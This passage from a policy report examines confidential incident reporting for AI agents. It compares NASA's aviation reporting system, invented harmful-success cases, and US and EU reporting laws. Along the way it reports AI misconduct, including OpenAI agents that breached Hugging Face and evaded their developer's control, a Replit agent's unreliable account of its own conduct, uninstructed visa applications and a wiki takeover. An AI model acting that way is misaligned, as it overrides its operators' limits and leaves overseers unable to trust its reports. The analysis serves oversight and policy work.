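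The controller expected the crew to follow the approach chart, which showed a minimum of 3,400 feet over that stretch. The crew expected the controller to mention any altitude limit they needed to avoid high ground. Each side therefore relied on the other to keep the aircraft clear of the mountain.

The crew only partly followed the clearance as they understood it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that the captain had noticed the 3,400-foot minimum and decided that it did not apply. He did not ask the controller, although another crew that questioned a similar clearance had received further instructions. The first officer also let the aircraft sink below 1,800 feet, the limit the crew thought they had, in icing and turbulence. The NTSB gave the decision to descend as the probable cause, but blamed unclear air traffic procedures for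 the misunderstanding behind it. It also criticised the FAA for leaving the confusion unresolved after several years of warnings.

The crash is therefore not a clear case of harm caused by following instructions. But it resembles the case of the retailer whose agent checks a supplier's prices "continuously", because both instructions left out a limit that someone needed.

About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same early descent on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA* quotes the NTSB's report, which says the airline had an anonymous safety programme, learned of the near miss and warned its own crews. According to the FAA, the airline also contacted the Dulles control tower, and they agreed that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 nautical miles out. The airline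 then decided it didn't need to take the matter further with the FAA. TWA's pilots never received the warning, and their clearance still came at 44 miles.

A retailer could easily do the same. If the supplier complained, the retailer might change "continuously" to "every ten minutes" and consider the problem solved, while other retailers kept giving their agents the original instruction.

### Why NASA receives the reports

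The FAA first ran its own reporting programme, which it started in spring 1975 with a promise not to use reports against the people who filed them. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes "misgivings in the aviation community" about giving sensitive information to the agency that punishes violations. Because of these misgivings, the FAA asked NASA to take over. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work on 15 April 1976, with the FAA providing funding and immunity and NASA handling the reports.

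NASA had relevant experience as well as independence. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the human-factors branch at NASA's Ames research centre had already begun work on an anonymous reporting system modelled on a military one. AOPA adds that the rules name NASA as the recipient of reports, instead of "some 'third party'", which helped to build trust. NASA also bars the system's analysts and managers from continuing to work for the FAA, an airline or a similar organisation.

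### What happens to a report

NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) reproduces a recent report from a private pilot flying up the Californian coast. The pilot called air traffic control at least four times without an answer, flew low to stay beneath controlled airspace, then turned to follow the shoreline and mistakenly entered the core of that airspace for about a minute. The pilot admitted losing track of the airspace, but also said that radio reception had been poor there for years and suggested installing a new transceiver on a nearby ridge. The FAA could have learned of the violation from radar, but probably not of the pilot's reasons or suggested remedy.

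A report like this goes through the following steps, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out.

1. The reporter submits a form, usually online. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators all have access to the system, and so does anyone else who wants to report a danger.
2. NASA records the date and time, and two analysts read the report within five working days. They decide how urgent it is and look for accidents and crimes, which NASA passes to other agencies with the reporter's name attached.
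3. Analysts combine reports about the same event and choose which ones to study in detail.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up anything that the form left unclear.
5. NASA removes identifying details, returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original report.
6. The edited report enters a public database. FAA's *Business Rules* puts the share of reports that get this far at less than 20 percent.

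If a report describes a continuing danger, NASA can alert whoever is able to remove it, such as an airport or an FAA office, but NASA cannot order anyone to act.

Most reporters no longer send their forms directly to NASA. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement*, a filing about the programme, NASA expects about 126,000 ASRS reports a year, with airlines forwarding 107,100 of them (85 percent) from their own reporting systems. An airline pilot can therefore file once, with the employer, and the report still reaches people outside the company. United's internal programme had no such connection in 1974.

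### What the immunity covers

Reporters get two kinds of protection. One is a binding regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, which prohibits the FAA from using a report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action. The ban does not cover accidents or criminal offences.

The other protection applies when the FAA finds out about a violation some other way, for example from radar. The rules are in Advisory Circular 00-46F, published as FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA may still record that a violation took place, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if:

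- the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate";
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the reporter in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the reporter can prove that they filed within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The circular is a statement of FAA policy without the force of law, and it does not protect anyone from a lawsuit by a person they harmed.

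The word "inadvertent" has caused disputes. *Richard L. Boeta v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2016), decided by a federal appeals court, concerned a pilot who had flown in airspace that required special authorisation. A company had given up his aircraft's authorisation four months earlier without telling him. Boeta reported the flight within ten days, but the FAA suspended his licence for 60 days, and the safety board upheld the suspension because he had chosen not to check the authorisation. Judge Wiener's opinion repeats an example from an earlier case, in which someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone who puts the cup on the edge of a table has made a "purposeful choice", even if they did not want it to fall. The court decided that Boeta's failure to check was inadvertent and cancelled the suspension.

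The retailer might do worse under this test. Nobody wanted to slow the supplier's API, but somebody chose to write "continuously" and not to set a limit, which looks more like putting the cup on the edge of the table.

### What ASRS has changed

In its early days, ASRS received about 400 reports a month. According to NASA, it received 11,992 in June 2026 and issued 35 alerts, roughly one for every 340 reports. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives totals of more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts.

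The replies to particular alerts are the clearest evidence that the reports lead to changes. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for one in use. After another alert, an FAA office found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and arranged a correction. In both cases, which come from NASA's briefing, someone identified a specific hazard and the organisation responsible acknowledged it.

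NASA also credits ASRS with contributing to much larger changes, including training that teaches crews to work as a team, the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule and the development of collision-warning systems. These claims are plausible but harder to assess, because many other people worked on the same reforms and NASA is describing its own programme. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented.

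Some warnings are ignored. In one of the reports that NASA published in August 2026, a controller described a small aircraft on a collision course with a jet approaching Teterboro Airport in New Jersey, and complained that controllers had been "screaming about this for years".

### Why the reports cannot give a rate

ASRS has far more reports than any AI incident database but, like those databases, it can't reliably show how often incidents occur. Filing is voluntary, so nobody knows what share of events the reports cover, and NASA warns in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify them.

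Yearly report counts can be misleading because they depend on how much flying there is, as well as how safe it is. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39 percent. The pandemic had grounded much of the fleet, so there were fewer flights to report on.

NASA tried to measure incident rates with a separate survey. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that the survey asked more than 29,000 pilots between 2001 and 2004 how many hours and flights they had flown and how many incidents they had seen. It therefore had the denominator that voluntary reports lack. But the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that flaws in the survey's design made the data too unreliable to show rates or trends. In a similar survey about AI agents, many principals would also be unable to say how many harmful runs they had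 seen, because each one looked like a success.

### The price-monitoring case in a system like ASRS

Suppose a similar system existed for AI agents, and the retailer's agent slowed the supplier's API without breaking the API's terms. An engineer at the supplier could file a report on the first day. ASRS accepts reports of hazards as well as mistakes and does not require the reporter to show who was at fault, so the engineer would only have to describe the traffic and its effects.

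In aviation, as with AI agents, danger can arise without anyone breaking a rule. In another report that NASA published in August 2026, a corporate jet was descending towards Hayward, California, when a small aircraft passed about 300 feet below it. The jet's captain blamed the design of the airspace, which funnels small aircraft through that spot as they avoid busier areas and high ground. The captain said such conflicts were common there and did not accuse the other pilot of a violation. A database compiled from news reports would probably not include an event like this, because nobody was hurt and apparently nobody broke a rule.

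Suppose a developer at the retailer notices the API's warnings a few weeks later and also files a report. Analysts could match the two reports by service and time, as aviation analysts do when two crews report the same near miss. They would have both the supplier's evidence of harm and the retailer's instruction, which public databases rarely obtain. They could call the developer to ask exactly how the instruction was worded, who chose the rate, and whether the warnings had reached the model. They could also ask the retailer to save its log before the usual deletion date.

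The published version would omit both companies' names but keep the word "continuously". An alert to the maker of the agent software might suggest a default limit on repeated requests, and an alert to API providers might suggest stating a limit in their terms. Other retailers could benefit without knowing where the problem first occurred.

Two of ASRS's rules would need changing for AI agents. ASRS destroys original reports to protect pilots, but investigators might need an agent's log to check whether it obeyed its instruction or misread it. A reporting system for agents could delete names and account details and keep the redacted log. ASRS also bans accident reports. A harmful success has already harmed someone, so a system that treated every loss as an accident would exclude the cases it was meant to collect. It could instead accept reports of lesser harm and send only serious cases, such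 as injuries or major outages, to a separate investigator.

### Pilots and principals

The example above assumes that someone at the retailer files a report. Pilots have several reasons to do so that the retailer lacks.

| | Pilot who flew too low | Retailer whose agent slowed an API |
|---|---|---|
| What they noticed | Often the event itself, from the cockpit | Prices arriving as requested |
| What they lose if it happens again | Possibly their life | Usually nothing |
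| What reporting protects | A flying licence | Often nothing, because no regulator was going to impose a penalty |
| What they can explain | What they saw, understood and decided | The instruction and permissions, but not always the agent's choices |

Immunity is probably the weakest part of the comparison. If the retailer stayed within the supplier's terms and broke no law, there is no penalty to waive. If it did break a rule, the violation might not count as inadvertent, because the retailer chose the instruction. The retailer is probably more worried about a lawsuit or bad publicity, which the FAA's waiver would not prevent. Some proposed safe harbors for AI companies would go further.

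People who do not share the danger also file reports. Controllers, dispatchers and mechanics, who work on the ground, filed 1,064 of the June 2026 reports, or about 9 percent. This does not show that they are less willing to report than pilots, since the number of people in each job differs and they see different events. However, most of these ground workers have professional licences to protect and are trained to recognise dangerous situations. A shop manager who uses an agent to check prices has no such licence or training.

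The supplier is more like the controller at Teterboro, who watched a conflict between two aircraft that other people were flying. Companies that run websites and APIs can see traffic from many agents at once, and are harmed when there is too much of it. Confidentiality would also be of some use to them, because a supplier may not want its customers to know how easily its service slows down, and the retailer responsible may be one of those customers.

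Engineers who build and monitor agents are another promising source of reports. They can understand logs, and some will notice a careless default before it harms anyone. But an engineer who reports an employer's product to an outside body may risk their job, and a regulator's promise might not protect them. It would help if companies forwarded internal reports, as airlines do, because the engineer would only need to tell a colleague. This would work only at companies whose managers wanted to hear about harm caused by agents that had followed their instructions.

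### Are there confidential channels for AI?

Organisations have copied ASRS in many fields. NASA's briefing lists rail, medicine, security, firefighting, shipping, law enforcement, public utilities and structural engineering, and its April 2026 newsletter adds construction and cybersecurity. Neither list includes AI, and no one appears to run a comparable service for AI agents.

Each existing alternative meets part of the need. The AI Incident Database relies on sources that readers can check, so someone with only a private account can contribute little. The OECD's planned reporting form would not by itself provide follow-up calls, immunity or a promise to delete the reporter's name. Developers' own disclosures are further from the ASRS model, because the company that built the agent decides what to publish.

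Whistleblower channels help people accuse an organisation of wrongdoing, whereas NASA gives improving flight safety as the sole aim of its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). When an agent follows its instructions and causes harm, an employee may think that nobody did anything wrong and so have no accusation to make. On a reporting form, the question "What happened, and who could be harmed next time?" would suit that employee better than "Which rule did the company break?"

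### Could agents file the reports?

Developers could also program agents to file reports automatically. This would address the problem of principals not noticing the harm, because the software already has the instruction, the actions and any error messages. In the Melbourne gym case, Andrew Bird learned of the waitlist removal from his agent's output.

Relying on the agent's judgement would be risky, though. Agents that overlooked a hazard on the screen, as many did in the *SEAM* tests, would presumably not report it. The Replit agent's account of its own conduct was also unreliable. Fixed triggers would be safer. For example, the software could prepare a report whenever a service repeatedly warned about excessive traffic, or whenever an agent changed a record belonging to someone other than its principal. A person could then check the report before it was sent.

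Volume would be another difficulty. If agents completed 2 million runs in a month and the triggers flagged 1 percent of them, analysts would receive 20,000 reports, well above ASRS's total for June 2026. Most would probably describe harmless events. Software could group similar reports, so an analyst would read one description of a faulty default instead of thousands.

Automatic reporting could also undermine trust. When NASA asked for public comments on its programme in 2025, one person warned that automated collection or processing of reports would probably harm safety if it could not guarantee anonymity, according to NASA. People may be even more wary of an agent that sends outsiders details of their business. Asking the principal's permission before sending each report would reduce that concern, but a principal who expected a complaint could refuse.

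### Who could play NASA's part?

The organisation that received the reports would need technical expertise and secure funding, and it must not have the power to punish the people who file them. It would also need legal protection against having to hand over their names. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* describes a system for US veterans' hospitals, modelled on ASRS, that had this kind of protection. A law shielded its data from legal discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit can demand the other's documents.

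NASA might be a reasonable candidate to run a system for AI agents. It already runs a second confidential system, for railways, under an agreement with the rail regulator. NASA puts the cost of processing reports at about $3 million a year for each system, or about $24 a report for ASRS. But NASA would have to hire people who understand AI agents, and the main reason for its success in aviation might not carry over. Pilots trust NASA partly because the FAA has promised in a regulation not to use what they tell NASA. No single US agency regulates AI agents across all the industries that use them, so none could make an equivalent promise.

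The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would be better suited to run a confidential reporting system, because it works on AI and does not regulate companies. In Britain, the AI Security Institute could run one, as it has the expertise to understand an agent's logs. Either would have to separate the staff who handle reports from those who test models with developers' cooperation, so that people who file reports do not suspect the institute of sharing their names.

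A non-profit could start sooner. METR already has investigators who can interpret agents' transcripts, and the AI Incident Database has editors who are used to sorting reports. Neither could grant immunity, and a court might order either one to disclose a reporter's identity unless it had already destroyed the record. A security company such as Enkrypt AI, which hosts the Agent Incident Registry, would have the same limits and also a commercial interest in the findings.

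For harmful successes, the lack of immunity may matter less than it would for pilots, because the most likely reporters are suppliers and website operators who have broken no rules. A non-profit could start with them and offer confidentiality, call-backs and alerts. It would still lack the principals' side of most cases and could not require them to provide it.

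## Which reporting laws would cover an agent that did as it was told?

Unlike a non-profit, a legislature can require companies to submit reports. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring some companies to report serious harm involving AI, and in October 2026 the US government began designing a federal process.

Two invented cases help to compare these rules. In both, the agent follows its instruction and stays within its principal's authority.

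- The retailer's agent checks a supplier's prices "continuously" and slows the supplier's API. As a result, 40,000 other shops that depend on the API lose about $10 each in missed sales, or $400,000 in total.
- A landlord tells an agent to cut an apartment building's heating bill. Neither the lease nor local law sets a minimum temperature at night. The agent turns the heating off on a freezing night, and an elderly tenant suffers hypothermia and permanent injury.

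### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires "frontier developers" to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The retailer and the landlord therefore have no duty to report, and neither do most companies that build agents on someone else's model.

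There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

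A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

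None of this strictly requires a malfunction, since a model that helps a terrorist build a weapon is doing what its user asked. But the legislature's findings name "malicious uses and malfunctions" as the sources of catastrophic risk, and harm caused by an agent following a careless principal's instructions fits neither category.

The retailer's case does not meet the severity threshold, because the harm was $400,000 and the threshold is $1 billion. At $10 of harm per shop, the agent would have to harm more than 100 million shops to qualify. Even then, the case would probably fail, because sending permitted price queries is not theft and the agent has not evaded anyone's control. A regulator might conceivably call the flood of queries a cyberattack, a term the law does not define.

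The landlord's case does not qualify because the landlord had not lost control of the agent in any ordinary sense. The injury is severe enough, since bodily injury to one person counts if it results from loss of control of a frontier model. If the landlord had told the agent to keep the building above 18 degrees and the agent had ignored this, the tenant could have suffered the same injury, and the developer would have had a much stronger reason to report it.

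A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report, but only from frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

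Members of the public can report through the same channel, so the supplier or the tenant could try. They would have to explain why the event was a critical safety incident, which would be hard for either of them. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information. Even if a developer reported a harmful success, the people running an incident database might therefore learn of it only as part of a total.

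### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents almost word for word as California does, so it doesn't cover either case, for the same reasons. Illinois has also passed a law that covers incident reporting by frontier developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

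New York's deadline is much shorter. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They are also exempt from public disclosure, and the office's yearly summaries begin in 2028.

A short deadline is useful only if the developer knows that something has happened. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the Philadelphia police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the false murder tip from Anthropic's model. The tip was far from a critical safety incident, but even if it had been one, neither state's deadline would have started until Anthropic discovered it.

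### The breach of Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents has already tested SB 53. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* quotes OpenAI calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident". The breach was not a harmful success, because Hugging Face had not agreed to let anyone into its systems. But it was far more alarming than a slow API, so it helps show how much the law leaves out.

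California officials said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The agents had apparently done two of the things listed in the law's definitions, since they carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control. But the breach probably fell short because nobody has reported deaths, injuries or anything like $1 billion in damage.

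The remaining possibility is deception, which is harder to rule out. The agents plainly got around OpenAI's controls, but to qualify, they would also have had to deceive OpenAI itself, in a way that the test was not designed to elicit and that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Careful readers could disagree about whether they did.

The narrow definition was partly deliberate. A California Assembly analysis records amendments that limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Pho reports that Wiener now calls choosing the narrower law a mistake. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also concludes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about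 serious incidents.

In November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to it, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI". A state can therefore sue over an event that its reporting law does not cover, but somebody has to disclose the event first. In this case, both companies had published accounts of it.

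Such events usually become known without a mandatory report. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, says the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that agents had breached.

### The European Union

OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the breach, according to GovAI. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold than the state laws and fits harmful successes better. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, sets out the definition in Article 3(49). An AI system's "incident or malfunctioning" counts as a "serious incident" if it has any of these results, even indirectly:

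- a person dies or suffers serious harm to their health;
- critical infrastructure suffers serious disruption that nobody can undo;
- someone breaches EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

The word "or" means that the definition does not require a malfunction. The tenant's injury is serious harm to health, so the landlord's case meets it even though the agent did what it was told.

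The retailer's case probably does not meet the definition of a serious incident. The shops lost $400,000 between them, but none lost more than about $10, and a missed sale may not count as harm to property. The definition gives no figure for "serious" and leaves unclear whether small losses can be added together, as they can under the OECD's definition. The European Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents for consultation in September 2025. But authorities have no experience of applying the rules to an agent like the retailer's, partly because the main reporting duty is not yet in force.

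That duty is in Article 73 and falls on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A provider must report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes a causal link, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

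Unlike the state laws, the EU AI Act also places duties on deployers. The deployer of a high-risk system must monitor it and, on identifying a serious incident, immediately inform first the provider and then the authority. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer directly. This is sensible for cases where an agent causes harm by following its instructions, because the deployer usually has the instruction and the log of what the agent did.

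It would not clearly apply to either invented agent. Price monitoring is not a listed use. The list includes some safety components in the supply of heating, but an agent that saves money in one building is probably not one. Hennis reports that a regulation passed in July 2026 also postponed the start of deployers' duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027.

A separate duty already applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". Article 55 requires them to track, document and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Commitment 9 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers this duty, with deadlines that also range from two to 15 days. The code's signatories include OpenAI.

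This duty applies whether or not the heating agent is a high-risk system. If the agent runs on one of these models, the model's developer may already have to report the tenant's injury. None of the other rules comes as close to requiring a report when an agent causes harm by doing as it was told. But the developer would first have to learn of the injury, and its logs would not record that the tenant was in hospital, even if they showed the model turning down the heating.

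Hennis thinks that the Hugging Face breach fits the Act's definition but that the takeover of DseWiki, the German programming wiki, does not. Nobody died in the takeover, no critical infrastructure stopped working, and posts on a dormant wiki fall far short of serious harm to property. Hennis's reading seems right, though no regulator has ruled on it. OpenAI's notification of the breach does not prove that the law required one, since a company may notify an authority out of caution.

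The EU's rules would add little to public records. Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential, and GovAI points out that developers do not have to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry.

| | California | New York | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers; deployers must inform them and the authority | Developers of models with systemic risk |
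| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | National market surveillance authority | AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | Up to 15 days |
| Harm threshold | One injury after loss of control; more than 50 casualties or $1 billion for a catastrophic risk | Same as California | Serious harm to one person is enough | Serious harm to one person is enough |
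| Malfunction required? | No, but the injury of one person counts only in limited circumstances, such as loss of control | Same as California | No | No |
| Are reports public? | No; yearly summaries from 2027 | No; yearly summaries from 2028 | Not routinely | Not routinely |
| In force? | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses | Yes |

### The federal measures of October 2026

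In October, after Anthropic disclosed its visa applications and police tip, the White House's new AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Hoefer reports that at its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force also adopted its charter.

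The next day, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents. The practices include notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The document uses the administration's term "super intelligence", or SI, for advanced AI.

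The practices centre on the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes a significant, "uninstructed" action that breaks or weakens the rules and safeguards its operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. As Hoefer observes, the visa applications look like a control incident, because the agent was supposed to work on a practice form.

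Unlike California's definition, this one sets no minimum harm, and an event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. But the agent must have done something it was not told to do. If the retailer had limited the agent to one query a minute and the agent had ignored the limit, that could be a control incident even if no shop lost money. When the retailer tells the agent to check continuously and 40,000 shops lose money, the agent has arguably acted as directed and has broken none of the retailer's rules. The landlord's agent also falls outside the definition, despite the tenant's permanent injury.

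Some of these cases could still count under a broad reading, because the definition covers "implicit" policies as well as explicit ones. The landlord presumably had an unspoken policy against leaving the tenants without heat. But the agent's action would still have to be uninstructed, and turning off the heating is an obvious way to follow an instruction to cut the heating bill.

Two of the practices could help anyway. Giving agents instructions that clearly state the scope of the task and any limits might have led the retailer to specify a rate. Creating channels for affected third parties to report incidents would let a supplier report one without knowing whether the agent had obeyed its owner. The supplier would still have to know whose agent it was.

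On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems and harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". That scope is broader than the definition of a control incident, but the retailer's agent took an action its principal intended, and only the effect on the other shops was unintended. NIST also plans to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, which could matter more for harmful successes than another definition.

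The task force met again on 12 November and discussed how to encourage providers of critical infrastructure to report AI-powered cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). But the US law on sharing information about cyber threats was due to expire in December (Constantin, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, 2026). CISA, which works with infrastructure operators, was also missing from the task force, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle without it. A channel for reporting attacks would not cover the retailer or the landlord, because neither attacked anyone.

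The demand for immediate disclosure does not seem to have become a settled duty. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding what to report, when and how.

### Definition, severity or the firms covered?

The table shows what keeps each invented case from being reportable.

| | Retailer's agent | Landlord's agent |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | The loss is far too small, and the agent did nothing on the list | Nobody lost control of the model |
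| EU: high-risk systems | The loss is probably not serious, and the system is not high-risk | The system is probably not high-risk |
| EU: general-purpose models | The loss is probably not serious | Possibly nothing, if the developer learns of the injury |
| Federal practices (voluntary) | The agent acted as instructed | The agent acted as instructed |

Severity requirements are probably the most common obstacle, because most harmful successes are likely to resemble the retailer's case more than the landlord's. Every binding law excludes, or probably excludes, losses that are small for each victim. But lowering the threshold would not be enough in California or New York. If both states cut it from $1 billion to $100,000, the retailer's case would meet the new threshold but still not be covered, because the agent did none of the things on the list.

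In the two states, the definition is the main obstacle to reporting a single grave injury. If the states removed "loss of control" from it and covered any death or bodily injury that a frontier model causes, the landlord's case could qualify. Legislators had a reason not to go that far. They wrote these laws to warn of catastrophes, and an office that received a report of every injury involving a popular model might miss the few that pointed to something worse. That is a fair defence of SB 53, but it also means that SB 53 is unlikely to fill the gap in incident databases.

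Another obstacle is that the laws cover a limited set of firms. Matias and Zhang report that about half of the AI agents people had downloaded by early 2026 were designed to operate in unconstrained environments, and that many agent tools supported finance and business operations. Most companies using such agents are not frontier developers. Some agents also run on models below the 10^26 threshold, for which SB 53 only encourages reports. Serious harm need not involve a frontier model, since University of Toronto researchers have shown that even models people can run locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

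Extending the reporting duty to deployers, as the EU has done for high-risk systems, would cover the people who have the agent's instructions, but it would not make them notice the harm. Even frontier developers, which have far larger security teams than a retailer, had overlooked much more obvious events. Matias and Zhang note that after the Hugging Face breach, other developers quickly found similar incidents of their own that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

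## What would lead people to report harm when nothing went wrong?

Few laws require anyone to report harm caused by an AI agent that followed its instructions, so most reports would have to be voluntary. A company deciding whether to file one has to weigh the staff time it would take and the lawsuits and damage to its reputation that could follow against the benefits of reporting.

### The retailer's calculation

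Suppose the retailer learns that its agent slowed the supplier's API and cost other shops $400,000. If the shops find out whose agent it was, the retailer has a one-in-four chance of having to pay for their losses, so its expected liability is $100,000. Bad publicity would cost it another $40,000. The table compares this case with an obvious malfunction that did the same damage to the shops but also wiped the retailer's own data. All the figures are invented.

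| | Harmful success | Obvious malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Liability and lost reputation if others learn whose agent it was | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| Chance that they learn if the retailer stays silent | 2% | 90% |
| Chance that they learn if it reports | 60% | 95% |
| Staff time for a report | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Profit lost by changing the agent's instruction | $10,000 | $0 |
| Value of the help the retailer gets in return | $1,000 | $15,000 |
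| Expected cost of silence | $2,800 | $126,000 |
| Expected cost of reporting | $96,000 | $121,000 |

The retailer would save $5,000 by reporting the malfunction but lose $93,200 by reporting the harmful success. The shops would probably find out about the malfunction anyway, and the retailer needs help with its own losses. But a report of the harmful success may be the only proof connecting the retailer to the harm. The retailer also profited from the constant price checks, so it would lose money by stopping them.

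About $58,000 of the $93,200 is compensation that the shops can expect only if the retailer reports. Reforms that make reporting cheaper for the retailer can therefore leave the shops worse off.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that a reporting system must be "incentive compatible", meaning that people who report honestly should see some value in doing so and should not face disproportionate penalties. They suggest offering reporters something in return, such as industry-wide data or technical support. In the example, that help would have to be worth more than $94,000 to change the retailer's decision.

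### Safe harbors

A safe harbor is a legal promise not to use a qualifying report to penalise the reporter. Gailmard and colleagues would protect companies that report promptly and openly, unless they were guilty of wilful negligence or misconduct. Kolt and Brass, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme.

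The retailer faces no penalty that the safe harbor could waive. If the safe harbor also protected it from lawsuits over the harm it reported, the expected cost of reporting would fall from $96,000 to $36,000, which is still $33,200 more than the cost of staying silent.

The main objection is that safe harbors can protect negligent companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor", as a necessary backstop to other rules. The exception for wilful negligence only partly answers this objection. It would deny protection to a retailer that ignored the supplier's complaints, but not to one that never thought about setting a limit, and harmful successes will often involve such carelessness. Legislators could instead waive fines but let those harmed sue. That would be fairer to the shops,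 but it would do little to persuade the retailer to report.

Existing systems tend to protect people who report voluntarily. Gailmard and colleagues compare 11 reporting systems and list four as protecting reporters from civil liability. Three cover drugs, vaccines or medical devices, and the fourth is aviation's ASRS, although the FAA's waiver for ASRS covers penalties rather than lawsuits. Two of the medical systems protect health care providers who report voluntarily, while manufacturers must report. A similar arrangement for AI would protect deployers and employees who report voluntarily, but not developers who only report what the law requires.

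### Keeping reports out of court

An evidentiary privilege prevents people from using a report as evidence in a lawsuit or obtaining it through legal discovery. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of health care providers in which 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents with this protection. The survey did not measure actual reporting.

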